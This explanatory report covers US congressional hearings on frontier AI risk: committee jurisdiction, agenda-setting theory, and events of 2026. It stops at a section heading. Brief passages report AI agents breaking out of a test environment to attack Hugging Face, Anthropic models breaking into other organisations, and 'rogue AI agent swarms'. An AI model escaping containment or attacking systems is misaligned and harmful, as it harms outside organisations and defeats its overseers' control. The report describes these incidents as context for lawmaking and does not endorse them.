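# Congressional Hearings on Frontier AI Risk: Agenda-Setting, Lawmaking and Publicity

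## What a congressional hearing is and how a bill becomes law

A congressional hearing is a meeting, usually public, at which a committee of the United States Congress questions invited witnesses. Since 2023, House and Senate committees have held many hearings on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law governing those dangers.

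Members of Congress have written many proposals. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed several bipartisan safety bills, none with enough support to move to the floor. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Meanwhile, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that states have gone ahead with their own rules.

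Political scientists give several accounts of what a hearing is for. It can put a problem on Congress's agenda, inform members or send a signal, help write a bill, or win publicity for the members who take part. Only helping to write a bill is aimed at passing a law, so the absence of a law does not settle whether the hearings achieved anything. Judging them requires knowing where hearings fit in the lawmaking process and what evidence each use would leave.

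Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from frontier models. It includes AI helping people make weapons, AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some pending bills use the same terms. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. Congress also debates how AI affects children, electricity prices and copyright, which are separate subjects. Exports of AI chips to China are a borderline case because they affect who can build frontier models.

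### Committees and their chairs

Congress does most of its detailed work in standing committees, permanent panels that each cover a set of subjects, called the committee's jurisdiction. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for instance, writes communications and consumer protection law, while the House Science, Space and Technology Committee oversees federal research programmes. Most committees have subcommittees, which can hold hearings and amend bills but cannot send a bill to the full chamber.

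A member of the majority party chairs each committee, and the ranking member leads the minority party's side. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Most of the chair's power comes from picking the few that will get a hearing or a vote, so a change of majority changes what a committee works on. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects Frank Pallone, the ranking member on Energy and Commerce, to replace Brett Guthrie as its chair in January 2027.

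Committee chairs guard their jurisdiction. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to be the next Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a select panel on AI, a special committee whose jurisdiction would overlap with those of existing committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Semafor story reporting that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own territory.

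### Kinds of hearing

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings. Confirmation hearings concern the president's nominees and matter little to this report. The other three types overlap in purpose, according to the guide.

A legislative hearing gathers information about one or more measures that the committee may later amend and vote on. In the strict sense, which is easier to check against the record, the measure is a bill that the chamber has already referred to the committee. The Congressional Research Service also counts hearings held before a bill is introduced. On 3 September 2026 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held such a hearing on drinking-water legislation, including unintroduced drafts, and AI entered the hearing through the water that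 data centres use. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk from advanced models, was before the same committee, and two weeks later its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, was still hoping for a hearing on it in November.

Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy. One example is the House Homeland Security Committee's session with Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on 18 November 2026, although AI came up only through the department's purchases. Representative Delia Ramirez told Mullin that she meant to look into surveillance by the department and its contractors. A week later, she and 26 other House Democrats wrote to twelve of those contractors, including Palantir and Clearview AI. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report both her statement and the letter in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

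Investigative hearings examine alleged wrongdoing by officials, private individuals or companies. Witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and testify under oath than at other hearings.

The official list has no name for a hearing that examines a problem without considering a bill or reviewing an agency. Political scientists call hearings without a bill nonlegislative, and many have treated them all as oversight. For *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald read the chairs' opening statements at 365 randomly sampled nonlegislative hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1969 to 2018. In about 45 per cent, the chair explored a problem without bringing up any agency's conduct. In another 7 per cent, the chair discussed agencies but focused mainly on the problem. One of his examples is a hearing from 1987–88 on why car insurance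 had become so expensive. No federal agency regulated car insurance, so the committee had no agency to oversee. The figures cover only one committee, and an opening statement gives only the chair's account of a hearing, but they justify treating exploratory hearings separately from oversight.

Exploratory hearings suit frontier AI because without a statute agencies have little to implement. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript of one in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The subcommittee met on 4 June 2026 to examine how frontier models and AI coding tools were changing cybersecurity. The chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, also promised to watch how the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, handled a new executive order on frontier models, and he mentioned a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models,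 so MacDonald's scheme would probably class this as a hearing with secondary oversight.

### From introduction to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. Referral can shape a proposal before any committee has looked at it. In June 2026, for example, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they broke it into smaller bills by subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act and went to Energy and Commerce.

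The committee may then hold a hearing but, apart from a few special cases such as the annual budget resolution, no rule requires one before a committee acts on a bill. A hearing does not oblige the committee to do anything afterwards, or to base the bill's text on the witnesses' testimony.

To send a bill on in the ordinary way, a committee must hold a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. The chair chooses the text and rarely schedules a markup without expecting a majority. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Roll Call in September 2026 that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, then asked whether it would get bipartisan agreement. After a successful vote, the committee reports the bill to its chamber, often with a written report that explains the provisions, records the votes and estimates the cost. The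 bill then goes on a calendar, which makes it eligible for floor consideration but does not guarantee it.

House leaders control what reaches the House floor. The House passes most bills under a procedure called suspension of the rules, with forty minutes of debate, no floor amendments and a two-thirds vote. For contested bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, writes special terms of debate, and a simple majority can then pass the bill. A bare majority in the Senate has no comparable way to force a vote. Ending debate there usually takes sixty votes and can use up several days. A lack of floor time alone can therefore stop a bill, and John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, mentioned the tight timetable when he said in September that he did not expect an AI proposal to get a vote.

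Both chambers must then approve identical text, either by trading amendments or through a conference committee that negotiates a compromise. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Donald Trump's opposition to AI restrictions matters long before a bill reaches him. A bill must complete these steps within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so unfinished AI bills from the 119th Congress expire when the 120th convenes on 3 January 2027.

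None of these stages depends on a hearing, and Congress can skip the committee stages altogether. A dispute over building permits in late November 2026 illustrates both points. Guthrie's committee had worked on the subject throughout that Congress and had written its own bill, the POWER Act. He counted 18 hearings and 81 witnesses in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*. The Rules Committee instead sent the Senate's text towards the House floor. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Jim McGovern, the Rules Committee's top Democrat, objected that the House was taking up a complicated bill without the usual hearings and markups. Guthrie supported the bill despite reservations. His hearings did not produce the Senate's text, though they may well have helped him judge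 it.

### Unanimous consent and the defence bill

The Senate usually avoids its slow regular procedure by unanimous consent, which lets it take up and pass a measure at once unless a senator objects. It can do this even with a bill that no committee has considered. Leaders check for objections in advance through informal processes called clearance and hotlining, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* (2017) describes. A senator who warns the leader of an objection has placed a "hold" on the bill. Unanimous consent suits uncontroversial measures because any one senator can force a bill back to the regular procedure.

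Rule XIV, which people sometimes confuse with unanimous consent, only lets a bill skip committee referral and go onto the Senate calendar. The majority leader asks for the bill's second reading and then objects to his own request. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rule XIV Procedure for Placing Measures Directly on the Senate Calendar* (2025) gives an example from November 2025, when Majority Leader John Thune did this with a bill to pay federal employees during a lapse in funding. Such a bill still needs sixty votes to end debate.

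The other shortcut is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress already means to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. Senate amendments generally do not have to concern the bill's subject. House rules are stricter, though the Rules Committee can propose to waive them. A sponsor who succeeds does not need separate floor time or a separate sixty votes. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 members circulated language from four chip-export bills for the fiscal 2027 defence act, and that both Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries favoured adding chip restrictions.

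A hearing's effects are harder to trace when Congress attaches provisions from one bill to another. A provision can become law inside a defence bill hundreds of pages long even if its original bill never left committee, so anyone who follows only bill numbers will miss it.

### What a hearing can do, and what would show it

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems receive official attention and others do not. If a hearing helped set the agenda, more hearings and bills on the subject should follow, and more committees should take an interest. A hearing could also support a committee's claim to the issue. If the claim succeeded, related bills should later go to that committee. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) found that jurisdiction rules are looser for nonlegislative hearings, which makes such a claim easier to stake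 without a bill. Timing matters because committees also respond to attention that others have created. An exit poll cited in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A burst of hearings in 2027 might owe more to this voter concern than to any earlier testimony.

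Hearings can also inform members, or signal to others that a subject matters by using scarce committee time on it. Nobody can observe a member's beliefs directly, so the best available evidence of learning is a change in what members say, such as a new term for the danger, a question that builds on an earlier witness's answer, or a reversal of a stated position. It is difficult to attribute such a change to a hearing because members also learn in private. Ogles told his June hearing that the committee had already held round tables and briefings with the leading AI laboratories. Evidence of signalling would also come from the audience, for instance from whether CISA changed its conduct after Ogles announced that his subcommittee would be watching.

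Lawmaking leaves the clearest record. If a hearing helped a bill, the bill should afterwards move through dated steps, from introduction to markup, committee report and floor vote. Introduction is weak evidence, since any member can introduce a bill at any time. A markup is much stronger evidence, because chairs seldom hold one without the votes to approve the bill. A provision in the final text that a witness had proposed is stronger still, whichever bill contains it.

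Publicity is the easiest effect of a hearing to find and the hardest to interpret, because members issue statements and circulate clips after almost any hearing, including those that lead to laws. When statements are the only result, the likelier explanation is position-taking, a public stand that earns a member credit whatever the outcome. For example, a member may never introduce a promised bill, or nobody may pursue a demand after the hearing. It takes time to tell. Ramirez, who listed her priorities to Mullin in November, was seeking to chair an oversight subcommittee in the new Congress, and her list could turn out to be a bid for the post, a work plan, or both.

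A single hearing often serves several functions. At the Banking Committee's session with Huang, senators were investigating possible evasion of export controls while House leaders weighed chip restrictions for the defence bill. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's ranking Democrat, argued that Huang "cannot be trusted" and that Congress had an obligation to legislate, and her remarks were in the news the next day. The hearing's effect on chip law can be judged from the text of the defence bill, and whether it exposed wrongdoing depends on what investigators can establish.

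## How hearings raise a problem and claim it for a committee

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones supplied much of the theory behind the idea that hearings help set the agenda. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they sought to explain why American policy on most subjects stays nearly the same for years or decades and then changes greatly in a short time.

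In their explanation, Congress can pay serious attention to only a few problems at once and leaves the rest to specialists, typically the committee that covers a subject, the agency it oversees and the industry concerned. They call this a policy monopoly when the same small group makes the decisions and outsiders accept its description of the subject. Complaints made inside a monopoly lead to small adjustments at most. Baumgartner and Jones call the overall pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for species that stay much the same over long periods and then change quickly.

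A group that keeps losing inside a policy monopoly has a reason to tell outsiders about the dispute, while the winners have a reason to keep it quiet. E. E. Schattschneider made this argument in 1960, and political scientists call the tactic conflict expansion. Newcomers may describe the problem differently, which changes its policy image, and they may look for a friendlier venue, an institution with authority to decide the issue. Each new venue draws more attention and more newcomers, so the process can reinforce itself.

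Nuclear power is the standard example. From 1946 one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote the country's nuclear legislation and promoted the industry it oversaw. In the 1960s and 1970s critics took their case to the courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Hearings multiplied and became more critical, and Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

### What a count of hearings measures

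Baumgartner and Jones tracked congressional attention by counting hearings on each subject over many decades. Their counts grew into the Policy Agendas Project, a public dataset that sorts hearings by topic. Hearings take up scarce committee time, and they can be compared across subjects and periods because each has a date, a title and usually a published record.

A hearing cannot be scaled down to match a small increase in concern, so attention tends to move in jumps. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) adds a second reason, that politicians watch each other and hurry to keep up once a few move towards a neglected subject. The paper tests this by comparing front-page coverage in the New York Times with later congressional hearings on the same topics from 1996 to 2006. More coverage preceded more hearings, and each extra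 story had a larger effect during a "media storm", a sudden and lasting surge of coverage. The paper does not treat the press as an independent cause, since newspapers also report real events, but it notes that the few earlier studies to test both directions found that politicians followed the media more than they led it. This suggests starting from the assumption that hearings on AI follow media attention.

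Counts of hearings have serious limits as a measure of attention. A hearing on a technology's benefits adds as much to the count as one on its dangers. On 1 December 2026, for example, a House Science subcommittee discussed how AI is "improving American lives", the phrase in the title of the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Counts would also normally omit roundtables and private briefings, such as a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which brought in AI executives and academics, according to an account on the office website of Rep. Min, a California Democrat.

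Even the choice between counting hearings and calculating percentages can reverse a result. According to Policy Agendas data in *Incentives and Competition for Information in Congress* (Lewallen 2012), the House Energy and Commerce Committee devoted an average of 18 per cent of its hearings to energy and the environment in 2001–06, and 26 per cent in 2007. But the committee held far fewer hearings overall in 2007, and the percentages work out at about 13 hearings a year on the subject in the earlier period and 11 in 2007.

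An annual count of frontier AI hearings would need a rule for all these cases, and for sessions that mention AI only in passing, such as the September 2026 hearing on drinking water. Under a loose rule, the count would almost automatically rise steeply as AI came up in hearings on other subjects. Dated events are better evidence of whether hearings led or followed.

### Staking a claim

A hearing can also affect which committee gets a problem. Jurisdiction rules are looser for nonlegislative hearings, and Talbert and colleagues, including Baumgartner and Jones, expected ambitious chairs to use this freedom to claim future authority over new issues. They also expected chairs to use it to force a reluctant rival committee to act, since a rival that does nothing risks losing the subject.

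They tested this on all hearings from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and also interviewed committee staff. The committees holding hearings on these subjects changed considerably over time, for both legislative and nonlegislative hearings, so even the formal boundaries between committees moved. Nonlegislative hearings were particularly important in redefining the issues and in helping chairs encroach on other committees' territory. All four subjects attracted intense national controversy at some point, so the study is a better guide to how successful claims work than to how often claims fail.

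David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) explains how a committee can turn a claim to an issue into authority over it. King distinguishes a committee's statutory jurisdiction, which the chamber's rules set out, from what he calls its common-law jurisdiction, which builds up through decisions about individual bills. When a bill on a new subject fits no committee's written description, the parliamentarian decides where to send it based on precedent and which committee has the best claim. A committee that has already held hearings on the subject can argue that the bill belongs to it. Later bills on the subject then go to the same committee. In King's account, the occasional major reforms of the committee system mostly formalize boundaries that have already shifted in this way. A hearing therefore matters more for its effect on a referral that may come years later than for the attention it gets at the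 time.

Lewallen's study covers a case in which committees had no new legislative jurisdiction to compete for. After Democrats won the House in 2006, Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a select committee on global warming and energy independence. John Dingell, the incoming chair of Energy and Commerce, objected. They compromised on a committee that could investigate and make recommendations but could not write or amend bills. Lewallen concludes that several standing committees changed their own hearings in response, because information also builds a committee's reputation and supports its claims to jurisdiction. Theories that treat legislative power as the main reward for gathering information predict that the standing committees would have left the work to the new panel.

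His figures only partly support that conclusion. Six standing committees had held hearings on energy or the environment every year since 2001. In 2007, three of them gave the subject a larger share of their hearings than their average for the previous six years, and three gave it a smaller share. The Science Committee had the clearest increase, from about nine hearings a year to 19. But 2007 also brought a new majority and a Speaker who had promised climate legislation by July, and either could have had the same effect.

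### The committees that claimed AI

Most committees have not had to expand their jurisdiction much to take up AI, because it affects something they already cover. The Senate Banking Committee's jurisdiction includes export controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them, according to a guide for members by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. That was the basis for questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has pursued the same subject. Its chair, Brian Mast, released licensing records in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues.

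The House Science Committee bases its claim to AI on federal research. Its chair, Frank Lucas, opened a 2023 hearing by saying he expected it to be "one of the first of multiple hearings" on AI in that Congress (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*). Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to take over the committee in January, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

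Energy and Commerce has the broadest jurisdiction of any House committee that writes policy law. By May 2026, its notable AI hearings had dealt with electricity demand and health care, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide. Frank Pallone, its likely next chair, has shown how the committee could use energy policy to address AI models themselves. In July he threatened a nationwide moratorium on data centres if Democrats won the House, arguing that construction should halt unless AI had guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

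Other committees have relied on describing AI in a particular way. The House select committee on competition with China held a hearing in June 2025 under a title ending "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). A year earlier, the Joint Economic Committee had discussed AI as a source of economic growth and better government (Miller, 2024). Neither committee can report legislation, so their hearings can influence how other members see AI but cannot get an AI bill referred to them. House Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity subcommittee held the June hearing on frontier models, can report legislation.

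The furthest stretch of a committee's jurisdiction came in September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Josh Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chairs, was investigating. Disaster management normally means the government's response to events such as floods and hurricanes. Hawley had also co-sponsored a bill on testing advanced AI, so the investigation let him use a subcommittee he already chaired to pursue a subject he already cared about. This is very close to what Talbert and colleagues describe, except that his claim may not last, because he will lose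 the chair when Republicans lose the Senate in January.

Committees can also lose access to a subject. In late November House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of two days of interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) cites Democratic sources who said their party had no part in the decision. In a statement that Hendrix and Jackson collected, Jim Himes, the committee's ranking Democrat, objected that regular intelligence briefings left his committee "uniquely positioned" to ask how chips had reached China. He also promised that it would pursue the matter in 2027.

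Hearings on frontier risk have so far mostly left committee jurisdiction unchanged. If they had changed it, bills on the subject should have started going to the committees that held the hearings. The most prominent House bill, the FRONTIER Act, instead went to Energy and Commerce, whose best-known AI hearings had been about other things. The committee more likely got the bill because of its long-standing authority over commerce and consumer protection. This is only one referral, though, and Talbert and colleagues looked at four decades.

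### The dispute over a select committee

With so many committees involved, some members want a single panel for AI. The idea predates the alarm of 2026, and Republicans have backed it too. At the start of 2024, "seemingly every committee" in the House was examining AI within its own jurisdiction, according to the Computing Research Association's *House Leadership Launches Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). House leaders responded with a task force of 24 members under Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it would include members of the Judiciary, Intelligence, Oversight, Energy and Commerce, and Science committees. The task force published a legislative roadmap that December.

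Obernolte then argued for a select committee. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they thought he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away". He denied this and said he did not mind if the resulting bills went to two or three other committees, adding, "I just think we need a nucleus to get it launched." Under this arrangement, the select committee would develop proposals and the existing committees would keep the right to vote on them. Committee leaders evidently doubted that this division would last, and their doubt was reasonable if King is right about how precedent builds up.

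House Democrats at first avoided the problem. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries set up a party commission on AI and made Lofgren and Pallone, the ranking members on Science and on Energy and Commerce, ex officio co-chairs, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025). Committee leaders could easily accept a party commission because it has no formal powers. By early September 2026 Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, were discussing a House select committee with Jeffries, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona was proposing a Senate version. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the House proposal in November, according to the Semafor report.

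The Senate argument became public at about the same time, during a leadership election. John Hickenlooper of Colorado was withholding his endorsement in the race between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He wrote to both, proposing a select committee and asking for a "day one plan" on AI. Van Hollen said he supported a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Schumer's spokeswoman replied that he was working with the incoming committee heads on an AI agenda. The Associated Press reported this in a story carried by the Florida television station WFTV.

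Incoming Senate chairs were guarded about creating an AI committee. Ron Wyden, who is to chair Finance, said he would "want to see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, who will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January, opposed it outright, saying that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December without saying where he stood, and three days later AP reported that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create the committee.

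The case for a single panel is strongest when a danger spans the jurisdictions of several committees. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, is about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. That subject involves research policy, commerce and national security, and no standing committee clearly has jurisdiction over it. But the Wall Street Journal reported that earlier AI working groups and committees had failed to get beyond basic proposals and road maps.

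The public exchanges have mostly left open whether the new committee could write bills, and much depends on the answer. Without that power, it would resemble Pelosi's climate committee and might have its effect mainly by provoking the standing committees to act. With it, the committee could become the one place where AI policy gets made. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held that position for nuclear technology, and its history shows that concentrating authority does not necessarily lead to stricter control.

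More than 50 advocacy groups have tried to influence who leads the committees. In a letter sent two days after the election, they asked Schumer and Jeffries not to give allies of the technology industry key committee chairs (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). They wanted chairs who would back binding rules, protect state AI laws and refuse money from the industry's political action committees.

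### What came first in 2026

Some members were specializing in frontier AI and drafting bills well before the summer, before the subject had wide attention. The cybersecurity subcommittee met on 4 June, and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had their testing bill. On 10 June Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as already split between cooperating on a compromise and seeking sweeping regulation.

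After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations in three incidents. Nineteen House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August to ask for immediate open hearings, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies under oath and independent experts on the dangers. For these members, at least, the breaches prompted the demand for hearings. In their letter (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), they cite the incidents and the threat to jobs, accuse Congress of having "completely failed to respond", and mention no earlier hearing or testimony.

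The larger reaction came in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned in a widely shared message that the company and its competitors were building systems they would be unable to control. On 9 September, the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress on AI, the California Democrat Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency, and Blumenthal, like Hawley, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face breach. On 13 September Jeffries called on lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Four days later 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026).

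Coxon's warning is a good example of conflict expansion because it took an argument from inside the laboratories to a far larger audience. The response from opponents of regulation also fits the theory. Cruz and the White House AI adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes, which would turn a dispute about safety into an ordinary partisan one. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

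The letter sent after an actual cyberattack drew 19 signatures and the one sent after a viral resignation drew 107, but this difference is weaker evidence of a threshold effect than it appears. The letters made different requests, Congress is usually away in August, and by September the election was close. Coxon's warning also followed the breaches, and members cited both. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of "rogue AI agent swarms" when they pressed party leaders for a vote on their bill.

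The hearing that brought safety researchers back before Congress took place on 30 September, about eleven weeks after the breach and three weeks after Coxon's warning, so it cannot have started the surge. In Nvidia's case, the hearing also came after the news. The New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that a businesswoman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Huang testified to the Banking Committee on 3 December.

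Part of the delay arose because the majority controls the schedule. Members who wanted hearings in August were in the minority and could only ask for them. By mid-September, Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess. A late hearing can mean that members were slow to notice a problem or that the majority did not want to discuss it, and here the evidence suggests some of both.

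Earlier hearings could still have helped Congress respond to the September warnings. Solender reports that the warnings revived existing bipartisan proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and a bill by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. It is hard to say whether hearings contributed to these bills, since the sponsors could have written them after private meetings alone. In the Journal's article, Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said of Coxon's warning that "this is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". AI safety researchers had testified to Congress in 2023. If Silverman is even roughly right about how the warning struck members, that testimony had reached few people outside the committee rooms.

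By the election on 3 November, the subject no longer needed a hearing to get attention. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. MeriTalk also expects Democrats to be able to fall back on hearings and investigations if legislation stalls or Trump vetoes it.

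In November, Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or comes under attack. Its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what had happened and advise Congress. A caucus is an informal group with no jurisdiction, so committee chairs don't have to give up any of theirs to accommodate it.

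## Hearings as sources of information and as signals

A committee that has taken up a subject still has to learn about it and convince others that it matters, and it can use a hearing for either purpose. The decision to hold a hearing can persuade people who never hear the testimony, even if the members who attend learn nothing.

### The informational theory of committees

Most work on hearings as sources of information and as signals starts from Keith Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991), which builds on models he developed with Thomas Gilligan. Legislators care about the results of the policies they vote on, but they are often unsure what those results will be. A law requiring companies to test AI models before release could prevent a disaster, or it could mainly delay useful products. Finding out takes time, so the chamber has committees specialise.

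The final decision still belongs to a majority of the whole chamber, which this literature calls "the floor". If most members of a committee want strict regulation whatever the evidence, they have a reason to exaggerate the danger. The floor knows this, so it discounts their reports and rewrites their bills. Committee members who expect this have little reason to study the subject.

Krehbiel expects a legislature to avoid filling committees with members whose views lie far from the chamber's, and to reward committees that do their work. Lewallen mentions two rewards scholars have proposed: control over floor debate and a chance to dominate conference negotiations with the other chamber. In this theory, a committee with mixed views is also more believable than a one-sided one, because members with opposite leanings would not exaggerate in the same direction. By the same reasoning, a joint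 warning from Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat, should carry more weight than one from either alone.

### Whether members learn from testimony

Napolio and Rezaee (2023) found that legislators take part, on average, in only a quarter of their own committees' hearings. This figure does not directly measure learning, since members who say nothing may still be listening and staff can pass on what matters. But it makes it unlikely that a typical hearing informs a whole committee at first hand, let alone the chamber.

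Members who attend hearings have often made up their minds. In a 1954 study of Senate Banking Committee hearings on price controls, Ralph Huitt found that members only reinforced the views they already held. Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* cites this study and two later ones on when testimony makes a difference. Esterling (2004) found that lawmakers' use of expert information depended on how uncertain and ambiguous the state of knowledge was. Kasniunas (2009) found that interest group testimony was more likely to influence a bill at markup when the committee was moderate and bipartisan and its chair was inexperienced. Esterling's finding suggests that frontier AI is a hard case for expert testimony, because specialists disagree about the size of the dangers.

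Hostile questioning may not make hearings much less informative. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande used congressional staff's judgements to rate exchanges at oversight hearings separately for information and confrontation. Members of the president's party were less confrontational but drew out about as much information as other members. The study covers oversight of government agencies, and company executives, who have trade secrets and lawsuits to consider, might react to hostility differently from officials who expect to face the same committee next year.

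The kind of information presented at hearings has also changed. The political scientists Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2016) coded hearings by the information they focused on and concluded in *Congressional dysfunction* that members were hearing more one-sided information and spending less time learning about possible solutions. They gave a fuller breakdown in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (2020), which covers 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all committee hearings in that period.

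They sorted hearings by purpose, according to whether each dealt with a problem, an agency's handling of existing policy, or a proposed solution such as a bill. They also sorted hearings by stance. "Positional" hearings present one side of a debate, while "exploratory", or balanced, hearings present more than one side or offer analysis without a witness's own opinion. Over the whole period, 44 per cent of hearings considered a solution and 69 per cent were balanced.

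The share of hearings about solutions fell in 12 of 19 policy areas, while one-sided hearings became more common in only five, including health and social welfare. Science and technology had the steepest fall in hearings about solutions, about four percentage points per Congress, but its hearings also became more balanced, by about two points per Congress. These estimates are rough because they rest on 309 hearings, or about 15 per Congress.

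Several of the frontier AI hearings fit that description, since they presented a range of views about a problem and had no bill under discussion. But the data end in 2010, and a hearing counts as balanced if even one witness disagrees with the others, so a panel of five AI executives and one critic would qualify.

Lewallen and colleagues accept that fewer hearings on solutions is not necessarily bad, since Congress also has to keep up with new problems and supervise agencies. But they worry about bills that members have not examined. The Senate Finance Committee held several hearings on the idea of revising the tax code, but the bill that became the 2017 tax law never had a hearing, and senators made handwritten changes in its margins on the floor.

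A hearing can fail to reveal problems in a bill. In 2015 the Senate Judiciary Committee heard four senators and four campaigners, all in favour of a bill against human trafficking, and none of them discussed its text in much detail. Democrats noticed a clause restricting money for abortion services only when the bill was about to reach the floor. It eventually passed 99–0, after a fight that delayed the vote on a new attorney general. An AI hearing can go wrong in the same way if witnesses agree that the technology is dangerous and nobody asks how a bill defines the models it covers.

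### Why holding a hearing can persuade

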